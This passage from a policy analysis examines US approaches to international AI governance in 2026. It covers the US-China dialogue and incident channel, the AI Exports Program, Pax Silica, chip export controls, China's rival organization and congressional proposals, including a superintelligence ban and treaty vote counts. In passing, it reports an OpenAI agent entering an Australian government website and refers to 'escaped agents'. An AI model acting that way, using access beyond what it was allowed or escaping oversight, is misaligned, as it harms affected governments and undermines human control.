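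These are good reasons to have the channel, but it can't replace wider reporting. Even a perfect channel between Washington and Beijing would not have warned Australia about the OpenAI agent that entered an Australian government website in June, and most developing countries have less influence than Australia with either the United States or China.

The two governments may also agree on less safety than everyone else would like. Both hope to win the AI race, and both leaders have refused to slow it. The United States and China would get most of the profits and power from frontier AI, while other countries could face its accidents with no say in the rules. Bessent's plan to roll out American practices to the world would let those countries adopt the practices but not help write them.

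Chinese officials present the dialogue as a supplement to the UN. On 28 September, a reporter said a bilateral mechanism seemed closer to the American model and asked whether it marked a change in China's position (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026). Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that the UN should be the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States. This lets China discuss risks privately with Washington while telling developing countries that it supports giving them a say.

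The rules on nuclear accidents offer a way to combine the two approaches. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments agreed on a convention that requires a country to notify, directly or through the IAEA, any state that a serious radioactive release may affect. The United States joined it and kept its hotline to Moscow. A similar rule for AI would require Washington to warn only the countries whose systems were at risk from a dangerous software flaw. The Trump administration does not seem to have proposed such a rule.

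### How this fits the rejection of global governance

On the narrow reading of "global governance", the arrangement with China fits American policy well. Kratsios told the Security Council in 2025 that he rejected centralized control and preferred cooperation between statesmen. The dialogue has no international staff, no votes that the United States could lose and no authority over any company. Either president could abandon it without anyone else's approval. Of the five functions that a global AI institution might have, it covers the exchange of views and, once the channel works, incident reports. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods might partly cover a third, but nobody has proposed Chinese inspections in the United States.

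The arrangement is much harder to reconcile with the administration's complaints about who takes part in international bodies. When the United States voted against the UN scientific panel in February, its diplomat warned of authoritarian influence and offered to work with like-minded countries instead. Seven months later, Trump agreed to discuss AI risks with Xi, and by November Bessent expected to exchange testing practices with Chinese officials. An official could answer that China can win votes from developing countries at the UN but has no majority to organize in a two-party dialogue. That distinction is fair, but it concerns bargaining power rather than whether authoritarian governments should take part.

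The administration showed the same preference on military AI. In November 2025, the United States voted against a UN resolution urging human control over nuclear weapons and another arranging a three-day meeting on military AI. A year later, according to Bessent, Trump agreed with Xi on human involvement in major military operations of any kind. The administration agreed to a broader principle with its main rival than the one it had rejected at the UN, so it seems to have objected more to the forum than to the subject.

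## Partnerships and technology exports offered in place of a global body

The Trump administration has offered friendly and undecided countries American technology instead of a new institution. If enough of them run their ministries and hospitals on American chips and models, American practice could become the norm without a treaty or a UN vote. CSIS describes this as setting "de facto standards and governance" by spreading the American technology stack, from chips to finished applications.

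The policy's two main parts are the American AI Exports Program, which helps companies sell abroad, and Pax Silica, which brings together governments that want secure supply chains for AI. Both get much of their influence from US control over exports of advanced chips.

### The exports program

Trump created the program on 23 July 2025 through the executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025). Under the order, groups of companies propose packages that the government then promotes. Each package has five layers: computing hardware and cloud services, data systems, AI models, security measures, and applications for fields such as health care or farming.

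The Commerce Department set out the conditions in a Federal Register notice (2026). An American company must lead each consortium. At least 51 percent of the hardware's value should normally come from the United States, and Americans must generally own at least 51 percent of the company behind the model. No member may come from a "country of concern", a category that includes China.

Commerce makes an exception for foreign companies it calls "National Champion Enterprises". They can supply the main hardware or the model, but only in a package for their own country. An Indian developer could provide the model in a package for India but not in one for Kenya. The exception gives a government that wants some technology of its own a reason to choose an American package, though Commerce decides case by case whether to grant it.

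American commercial diplomats offer foreign buyers a "menu" of the chosen packages. The consortia can also get faster export license reviews and referrals for federal loans, loan guarantees and political risk insurance, but none of this is guaranteed. In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios added a "Tech Corps" of volunteer experts and new financing for developing countries, partly through the World Bank, according to the Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). So the administration was willing to use an existing global institution to help pay for American AI.

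The order also tells the State Department to help partner countries create "pro-innovation" regulation and to study foreign measures that could make American products less competitive. This is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's argument that AI rules must be local, unless the department only gives advice.

Commerce began taking applications on 1 April 2026, more than eight months after the order. It received 78, three times as many as expected, and officials worried about having too few staff, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). On 16 November it named the first 33 consortia, led by 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) notes that selection brings government support but not an export contract.

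Salesforce, a business software company, leads one consortium. Its package runs AI agents on its own models and other companies' models, using cloud infrastructure in the United States (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). Commerce was due to open a second route on 30 November for companies pursuing a single deal, which need not supply all five layers. By early December nobody seems to have announced a sale under the program.

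*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warns that the government could end up approving deals that companies would have pursued anyway. The worry is reasonable, since Microsoft and IBM are already well known to most foreign governments. A better measure of success would be the number of buyers who would otherwise have chosen a Chinese supplier. The Commerce Department says that proposals for markets where buyers might otherwise do so will generally have a stronger case, but it has no results yet.

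### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, a text of under two pages, governments say they want to reduce "excessive dependencies", respond to dumping and overcapacity, and cooperate in enforcing their own policies on sensitive technology. The declaration does not name China, though dependence, dumping and overcapacity are common complaints about the country. The governments also promise to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology.

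The declaration places very few obligations on members. It often uses verbs such as "encourage", "seek" and "intend", and sets up no secretariat, budget or voting procedure. It calls trustworthy AI systems "essential" to security and prosperity but gives no test for deciding which systems are trustworthy.

Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica, counted 24 member countries in June 2026, according to IANS's *AI security* (2026). They include Japan, India, Israel, Britain and the United Arab Emirates. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced that the EU had also joined. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, adds Taiwan to the list and notes that critics find it odd that Canada and Mexico are absent.

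### The Washington summit and "innovation sovereignty"

The State Department hosted the second Pax Silica summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026. At the summit, 35 countries and regions signed a further text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which Helberg called the Declaration on AI Opportunity. The Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026) confirms the number of signatories.

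The joint statement supports "pro-growth" regulation and sets out plans to work together on energy, minerals and semiconductors, make cross-border investment easier, and "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack". It covers both open and closed models. It does not mention AI incidents or tests for dangerous capabilities.

Helberg presented the statement as part of a larger idea, "innovation sovereignty". Like Nathaniel Fick under Biden, he contrasted his idea with digital sovereignty, the aim of controlling technology at home. According to IANS, he said a country's real sovereignty lay in its ability "to contribute to tomorrow's breakthroughs", with each partner specializing in what it does well.

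The idea is attractive to a country like the Netherlands, which makes machines essential to the chip industry. It has less to offer a country without chip factories, minerals or much capital. Such a country would mostly be a customer and could lose access to the technology it buys.

Helberg named three practical projects that Pax Silica has also begun: a $50 million aid package called "Pax Pass" for an AI logistics platform in Panama, a manufacturing curriculum developed with Stanford University, and an economic security zone in the Philippines. Bean found few tangible results after the June summit but still considered Pax Silica the group of its kind best placed to advance American technological leadership.

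### What these arrangements do and leave undone

| Function | Exports program | Pax Silica | US chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange views | Only with buyers | Yes | In talks over licenses |
| Assess the science | No | No | No |
| Develop tests and standards | Spreads American practice through sales | No shared tests or standards | Sets security conditions for chips |
| Share incident reports | No | No | No general channel |
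| Inspect and license | No | No, though the UAE has proposed tracking chips | Yes, for hardware, by the United States alone |

The gap in incident reporting matters even to close partners. Australia belongs to Pax Silica, but neither text would have entitled it to a warning about the OpenAI agent that entered one of its government websites that June. Helberg acknowledged this kind of danger when he told the summit that Washington was managing the release of its most advanced models carefully so that "friends and partners" did not get attacked, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). That approach left both the decisions and the information with the United States.

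### Chips as a source of influence

Other governments can ignore a speech by Vance or Kratsios, but a government that wants a large data center usually needs American-designed chips. If those chips require an export license, the Commerce Department can refuse it or attach conditions, and can hold back later shipments if the buyer breaks those conditions.

In January 2025, days before Biden left office, his administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the license requirement for advanced chips to the whole world. The rule sorted countries into three groups. Close allies would have faced few limits, China and other rivals would have had almost no access, and most of the rest would have faced caps. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, which nobody had enforced, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

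Under the Biden rule, each country would have known its status, but many friendly governments would also have learned that Washington did not fully trust them. Trump's officials have preferred to bargain with governments one at a time. On 23 November 2026 they agreed to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Two thirds would go to data centers that American companies run there, and the rest to Qatar's national AI company.

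In return, Qatar accepted rules on who can enter the data centers, who can use the chips remotely, and how operators check their customers' identities. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance "on an ongoing basis". This resembles a small inspectorate, except that the inspector is a single supplier country that is not itself inspected. The rules cover access to the hardware, and the department's announcement does not mention how dangerous the models running on it may be.

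The administration also still uses general rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the same regulation that rescinded Biden's, requires a license for chips going to data centers anywhere that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that chips will be diverted. American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt in those five countries. The bureau threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status under the export rules.

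Singapore's membership in Pax Silica did not spare it. That is defensible if chips were leaking through Singapore to China, but it shows other members how little the promise of access to "trusted partners" protects them. The administration's policy on China has also been uneven. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* notes that, in the same week as the first Pax Silica summit, the government announced it would let Nvidia sell its advanced H200 chips to China.

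The United Arab Emirates has proposed a system that would let Pax Silica members verify where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). If the system worked, it would help enforce export controls, and it might also weaken the American argument that nobody could verify a common limit on frontier AI.

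### Does adoption set the rules?

The Gulf deals are the best evidence that the approach works. Qatar wanted the chips, so it agreed to security conditions that the UN could not have imposed. Negotiating the same conditions internationally would probably have taken years, and China would have opposed them.

The evidence is much weaker for rules about AI itself. Buying a package may commit a ministry to American cybersecurity practices, although the Federal Register notice also allows "comparable frameworks" that suit the local market. None of the five layers is an evaluation of how a model could be misused. Because the United States has few binding rules for frontier developers, a country that adopts an American model largely adopts its developer's choices, which the developer can change.

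The EU signed the Pax Silica Declaration, but its AI Act still applies to American companies that sell there. European governments apparently saw no conflict between buying American technology and regulating it.

Dependence on American technology can also make buyers nervous. The National reports that in June 2026, the month of the summit, the Commerce Department made Anthropic disable foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its latest models. A State Department representative said that protecting critical technologies was compatible with American dominance, and that Pax Silica was built on that understanding. The order may have had good security reasons, since Anthropic said the department had cited a risk of the models falling into the wrong hands. But a foreign hospital that relied on such a model would learn that Washington could switch it off, and that risk is the main argument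 for digital sovereignty.

### The Chinese alternative

Critics often object that the American approach leaves formal institutions to China. In 2025, CSIS warned of a "leadership vacuum" that China seemed ready to fill. On 16 July 2026, China held a ceremony in Shanghai to sign the founding agreement of its World AI Cooperation Organization, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres attending. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed as founding members, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

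Brazil, Serbia and Cuba also signed, according to DW, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) counts ten African members. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam followed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). These five brought the total to at least 34, almost as many as signed the American statement in Washington.

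Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, gave the clearest American response three weeks before the signing ceremony. He told the Pax Silica summit that "we must dispel the myth of AI global governance" developing in bodies like the UN and the "so-called" World AI Cooperation Organization, IANS reported. He argued that private companies had built the most advanced AI and that no state-directed rival could keep up. American officials do not seem to have given a fuller response since the signing.

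Landau's confidence has some basis. The Chinese ministry says the organization will promote cooperation and "global governance" of AI, but mentions no power to inspect companies or license models. A country can join without adopting China's technology or giving up America's. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, and Bean says the second phase of Pax Pass is meant to include Indonesia, which is not a member of Pax Silica. CSIS also found that China's heavy investment in international standards bodies had produced mixed results.

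But the Chinese organization has a treaty and a headquarters, whereas Pax Silica depends on a declaration that a later president could ignore. An organization that starts with little to do can take on more work, which is what American officials fear at the UN. The Chinese organization also offers developing countries a formal place in a body that may write shared rules, which an export package does not. If it creates a channel for reporting AI incidents, its members will have something that the United States has not offered its own partners.

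## What members of Congress want from international AI bodies

Members of Congress have proposed a wider range of international arrangements for AI than either president has. Some want a coalition of allies to write voluntary standards, while others want a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Most of these proposals exist only as letters, statements and bills that neither chamber has passed, so they are better evidence of what members might support than of what the United States is likely to do.

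### What senators said about an IAEA for AI

On 16 May 2023, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI researcher, raised the idea of an international AI agency before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Sam Altman defended the idea, six days before OpenAI published its own proposal for one. Richard Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, then said that even a great American agency could do nothing about "what's going to bombard us from outside the United States", according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He asked how anyone could give an international authority the power to regulate everyone fairly.

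Marcus said the diplomacy was "over my pay grade", but he argued that companies had an economic reason to be supportive, because training a model is expensive and no developer would want to train a different version for each of 190 countries. Altman cited the IAEA as a precedent. He thought the United States could make international standards work because it had power over the companies involved and competitive chips were in limited supply. He was describing American standards that other countries would join, which is closer to Scott Bessent's later plan to "roll out" American practices than to an agency where every member has a vote. Durbin ran out of time and did not say whether he was convinced.

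Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, was the strongest supporter of licensing. He compared AI to nuclear power plants, which nobody can build without a license, and wanted an American agency that could take away a developer's license. He was more guarded about a "world organization", warning that it would never get things quite right unless it dealt with China. Altman replied that the controls needed to have global effect but that a world organization might not be necessary. Most congressional proposals in 2026 tried to meet Graham's condition by starting with China.

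Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, said the IPCC had given countries a common understanding of climate change even when they disagreed about what to do. He asked which international body could lead a similar conversation on AI while reflecting American values. Marcus said the UN, UNESCO and the OECD should all be involved. The UN has since created a scientific panel much like the one Coons had in mind, and the Trump administration voted against appointing its members.

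Other senators doubted that the government could regulate AI well even at home. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might damage it by rushing to regulate. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, could not imagine a licensing scheme for such a vast technology, although she agreed that more advanced AI would call for serious controls. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, opposed creating a new American agency to license AI. An international licensing agency would have faced these doubts as well as Graham's about China.

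### American licenses first

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney (R-Utah), Jerry Moran (R-Kansas), Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island) and Angus King (I-Maine), who caucuses with the Democrats, proposed a licensing system for future AI models. Their letter (Senator Reed's office, 2024) covered only the dangers of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons. The system would apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations that were either general-purpose or intended for work in those fields.

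The controls would start with hardware. Companies that sell or rent out large amounts of computing power would report big purchases and check who their customers are. Developers would notify the government before training a model, build in safeguards and protect the model from theft, and would then need a license to release it. Low-risk models could be open to everyone, and riskier ones might go only to vetted customers.

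These powers are close to those OpenAI had wanted for an international agency, but an American office would hold them. The senators suggested the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or a committee of existing agencies. They wrote that the framework should "also serve as the basis for international coordination", but did not say what form the coordination should take.

Starting with domestic rules makes sense because a government that licenses its own developers can bring trained staff, test results and working definitions to a negotiation, and can ask other countries to do what it already does. But "domestic first" can also become a reason to delay an international agreement for years, particularly as the four senators wanted American companies to keep their advantage over foreign adversaries.

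The threshold would also be harder to maintain internationally. Altman told the 2023 hearing that a threshold based on computing power would need to change as algorithms became more efficient, and said he preferred one based on what a model could do. The senators planned to review their threshold regularly. A single government can do that fairly easily, but the parties to a treaty might have to renegotiate the threshold each time.

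The four senators had addressed their letter to the leaders of the Senate's bipartisan working group on AI, who published their *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* a month later. The roadmap called for emergency funding to bring civilian spending on AI innovation to at least $32 billion a year. It largely avoided the threat that AI might pose to human life, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). Romney told Roll Call that the United States had so far done nothing to restrict uses of AI with "existential" consequences.

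That December, Romney's group and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, turned the framework into a bill to create an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. They called it the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Hassan's office. The bill's name suggests that they hoped to present safety rules as a way to stay ahead of rivals. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later, and Romney retired from the Senate.

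### A coalition of allies

The proposal with the broadest support in both parties would require much less of companies. In 2024 Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* with seven other senators, three of them Republicans. The Commerce Committee reported it to the full Senate on 18 December, but it lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later.

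Young and Cantwell tried again on 26 February 2026, introducing the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat. The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee. It will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The bill would form a coalition with American allies "to cooperate on global standards", according to Senator Young's office (2026). It would also create a multilateral research program for scientific and academic institutions around the world, an idea from a committee that advises the president on AI. The part of the bill on international cooperation also covers standards and tests, which its heading calls voluntary.

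A coalition of allies would fit the administration's stated preference for working with like-minded countries. Unlike Pax Silica, it would be based on an act of Congress, so a later president could not abolish it alone.

Such a coalition might add little to the network of AI testing institutes. It could also add to the number of AI forums, which Young had complained about in 2023. A group of allies would presumably leave out China, whose participation Graham considered essential.

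Some senators are mainly concerned with staying ahead of China. In November 2025, Coons and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate resolution *Affirming the critical importance of preserving the United States' advantage*, which states that the United States should achieve and maintain "artificial intelligence dominance". It supported keeping the most advanced chips from China and was backed by senators from both parties, according to Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025). *S.Res. 490* (2025), a page on the unofficial tracker Congress Docket, lists it as referred to the Foreign Relations Committee. The resolution would not be binding even if the Senate adopted it.

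Coons had praised the IPCC two and a half years earlier and may still hold that view. A senator can want scientists from every country to agree on the dangers of AI and also want to deny China the chips to build it. The two aims conflict more when the United States wants something from Beijing in return.

### Letters before the Xi visit

Democrats in both chambers wrote to the administration shortly before Xi Jinping visited Washington on 24 September 2026. On 18 September, 29 House Democrats wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Bessent. Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs led the group, which also included Ted Lieu of California. They wanted shared standards and "red lines" for AI safety, a permanent channel for emergencies and for reporting "anomalous events", and talks between American and Chinese researchers. They also wanted the two governments to address the spread of advanced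 AI to others, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026).

A week later, Trump and Xi agreed to start an AI dialogue and open a channel for incidents. The letter probably did not cause the agreement, since Bessent had been discussing AI with Chinese officials for some time. Still, the administration's most significant international agreement on AI was close to what House Democrats had asked for. The members' phrase "anomalous events" may cover more than the "serious" incidents Bessent later mentioned, because an AI agent can behave strangely without doing harm.

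On 23 September, Cantwell and 16 other Senate Democrats sent Trump a more ambitious letter. They asked for a formal agreement with China on "guardrails and global standards" for frontier AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. The agreement would cover how models are developed, tested and monitored, and how humans keep control of autonomous systems. The senators also wanted "technological verification", meaning technical ways to check that each country kept its promises. They also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced AI, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026).

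Trump and Xi did not agree to standards, verification or a pause. Like Bessent, the senators expected the rest of the world to follow the United States and China, writing that whatever guardrails the two countries developed would "serve as a standard" for AI everywhere. They said many other countries would need to cooperate later, but by then the two largest AI powers would have settled the main terms.

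Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, made the strongest proposal on inspection. He called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He did not say who would inspect whom. The two governments could inspect each other without an international agency, as the United States and Russia did under New START, their 2010 treaty on nuclear weapons. That would presumably let Chinese officials into American laboratories, which many members who favor checks on China might find hard to accept.

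### A worldwide ban on superintelligence

Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who caucuses with the Democrats, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed the strictest limit, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They announced it on 3 September 2026 and released it on 23 September. It did not yet have a bill number that day, and its later status is unclear.

At home, the bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans to the department before building a model and get its approval before releasing it. People who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty", according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Sanders's office.

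The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements that prevent anyone from building superintelligence. The new department would pursue them with the State Department. Washington would also coordinate with allies and use measures such as export controls to pressure countries that refused to sign. A separate bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, would similarly pressure countries without adequate AI safety laws by controlling exports of advanced chips to them.

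A ban would need some way to detect violations and a definition that all the parties read the same way. Senator Sanders's announcement does not describe an international inspectorate. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill from his office, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. One government could argue that its best model had already reached that level, and another that no model would for years. The bill also bans systems with certain warning signs, including the ability to deceive people, and this arguably covers models already in use.

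Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Their objection is reasonable, because Chinese developers could catch up during the pause. Sanders and Casar could answer that the United States has little chance of persuading China to ban something that American companies are racing to build. A law that took effect only once other countries agreed to similar limits would address both concerns, but it would leave American development unrestricted until then.

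The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the two sponsors but did not endorse their ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, had called earlier that month for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi. A member of Congress could therefore support a treaty limiting frontier AI and still vote against this bill.

### Where the division follows party

| Proposal | Main supporters | Function | With whom | Status |
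|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing framework and bill, 2024 | Romney, Moran (R); Reed, Hassan (D); King (I) | License models at home | To be decided | Lapsed |
| Future of AI Innovation Act, 2026 | Young, Blackburn (R); Cantwell, Hickenlooper (D) | Develop standards | Allies | In committee |
| AI dominance resolution, 2025 | Cotton (R); Coons (D) | None; limits chip sales | None | In committee |
| House letter, 2026 | 29 Democrats | Exchange views; set standards; report incidents | China | Sent |
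| Senate letter, 2026 | 17 Democrats | Set standards; monitor and verify | China, then others | Sent |
| Khanna's statement, 2026 | Khanna (D) | Set standards; inspect | China | Statement |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | Sanders (I); Casar (D) | License at home; ban by treaty | All countries | Released |

None of the bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. The two parties have cooperated most on voluntary standards with allies and on keeping chips from China. Some Republicans, including Romney and Moran, were willing to license frontier models, at least in 2024, as long as the licensing authority was American. Some members of both parties have accepted strong powers over AI companies without wanting foreign officials to hold them.

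The partisan division is clearer on agreements with China. Everyone who signed the two letters was a Democrat. IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026) reports that senators from the two parties clashed over AI, trade and human rights during Xi's visit. But the letters may exaggerate the division, because they publicly pressed a Republican president six weeks before an election. Republicans who supported talks also had little reason to sign, since Trump was already holding talks.

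Democrats' aims toward Beijing may also conflict. On the eve of the Trump-Xi summit, Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim held a news conference about it as Democrats pressed Trump on chip controls, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Washington would have less to offer China in return for accepting verification if it tightened those controls at the same time.

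The UN matters much less in these proposals than China or American allies do. Members who oppose its work on AI can act against it without an AI bill, because Congress can attach conditions to overall US funding for the UN.

### What Congress can do without the president

Courts are unlikely to enforce a law that orders a president to negotiate a treaty, and Congress cannot cast the American vote at the UN. If the Sanders bill became law, Trump could still hold just one meeting on superintelligence and report that the other side was not interested.

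Congress has more influence through its control of funding. Lawmakers could set aside money for the network of AI testing institutes or the UN panel, or forbid officials to spend anything on leaving such bodies. They can attach these provisions to spending bills that a president would find hard to veto. The result would still depend on officials who opposed the policy, and Congress can send money to an institution much more easily than it can get American experts to take part.

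Congress could probably do the most by passing domestic law. A law requiring AI companies to report escaped agents within a day or two would give Washington information to share through the US-China channel. Congress could also help allies such as Australia by requiring officials to warn affected countries. Neither requirement would need a new international body, but Trump would have to sign the bill or Congress would have to override his veto.

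Democrats will have a majority in the Senate when the new Congress begins in January 2027. Before the November election, Republicans held 53 seats and the Democratic caucus held 47 (Stanton and Bickerton, 2026, *Midterms map shows Senate before and after*). Mary Peltola's victory in Alaska brought the caucus to 56 seats (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*), including two senators who caucus with the Democrats (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*).

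A Senate majority can block the president's nominees, as Elliott (2026) notes in *Democrats Win Senate Control in a Major Blow to Trump*. Senators could refuse to confirm an ambassador or an under secretary of state until the administration explained, for example, how the channel with China works. Democrats will also lead the committees, so they can schedule hearings and demand documents. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, is in line to chair it and could bring her bill with Young to a vote there.

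### The votes for a treaty

A treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. If all 56 members of the Democratic caucus were in favor, it would still need 11 of the 44 Republicans in the new Senate. In the old Senate it would have needed 20 Republicans.

| Senate action, with all 100 voting | Votes needed | Republicans needed before the midterms | Republicans needed from January 2027 |
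|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill once debate has ended | 51 | 4 | 0 |
| End debate on most bills | 60 | 13 | 4 |
| Approve a treaty | 67 | 20 | 11 |
| Override a veto | 67 | 20 | 11 |

Each Democrat who voted no would raise the number of Republican votes needed by one, while absences could lower it. If 16 Republicans stayed away, 84 senators would be present and the 56 Democrats would make up exactly the required two thirds. Opponents would be unlikely to stay away from a vote on a treaty they cared about, since 34 of them could defeat it by attending and voting no.

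Winning eleven Republican votes would be difficult but possible. Thirteen Republicans voted for New START, which included mutual inspections, when the Senate approved it 71 to 26 in 2010. An AI treaty would probably be harder to pass, because New START mostly limited weapons that governments owned, whereas an AI treaty would restrict some of the country's most valuable companies. It would also start with few obvious Republican supporters. Romney has left the Senate, and Democrats won Graham's seat in November. Young and Moran have supported international standards or domestic licensing, but neither position commits them to a treaty. Even with both their votes, supporters would need nine more Republicans.

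An easier route is for Congress to approve an international agreement by passing an ordinary law, as it usually does for trade deals. Unless the Senate changes its rules, supporters would need 60 votes there to end debate, so four Republicans would be enough if the Democrats stayed united. The House would also have to pass the law. If Trump vetoed it, supporters would need two thirds of both chambers, which in the Senate means 11 Republicans, the same number as for a treaty.

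Both routes also require a president who wants an agreement, because only the president can negotiate one and bring the country into it. The new Senate will sit until January 2029, and Trump's term ends later that month. A successor elected in 2028 would take office after the next Senate had convened, possibly with a different majority. So unless Trump leaves office early, the 56 Democratic votes can help approve an AI treaty only if he submits one.
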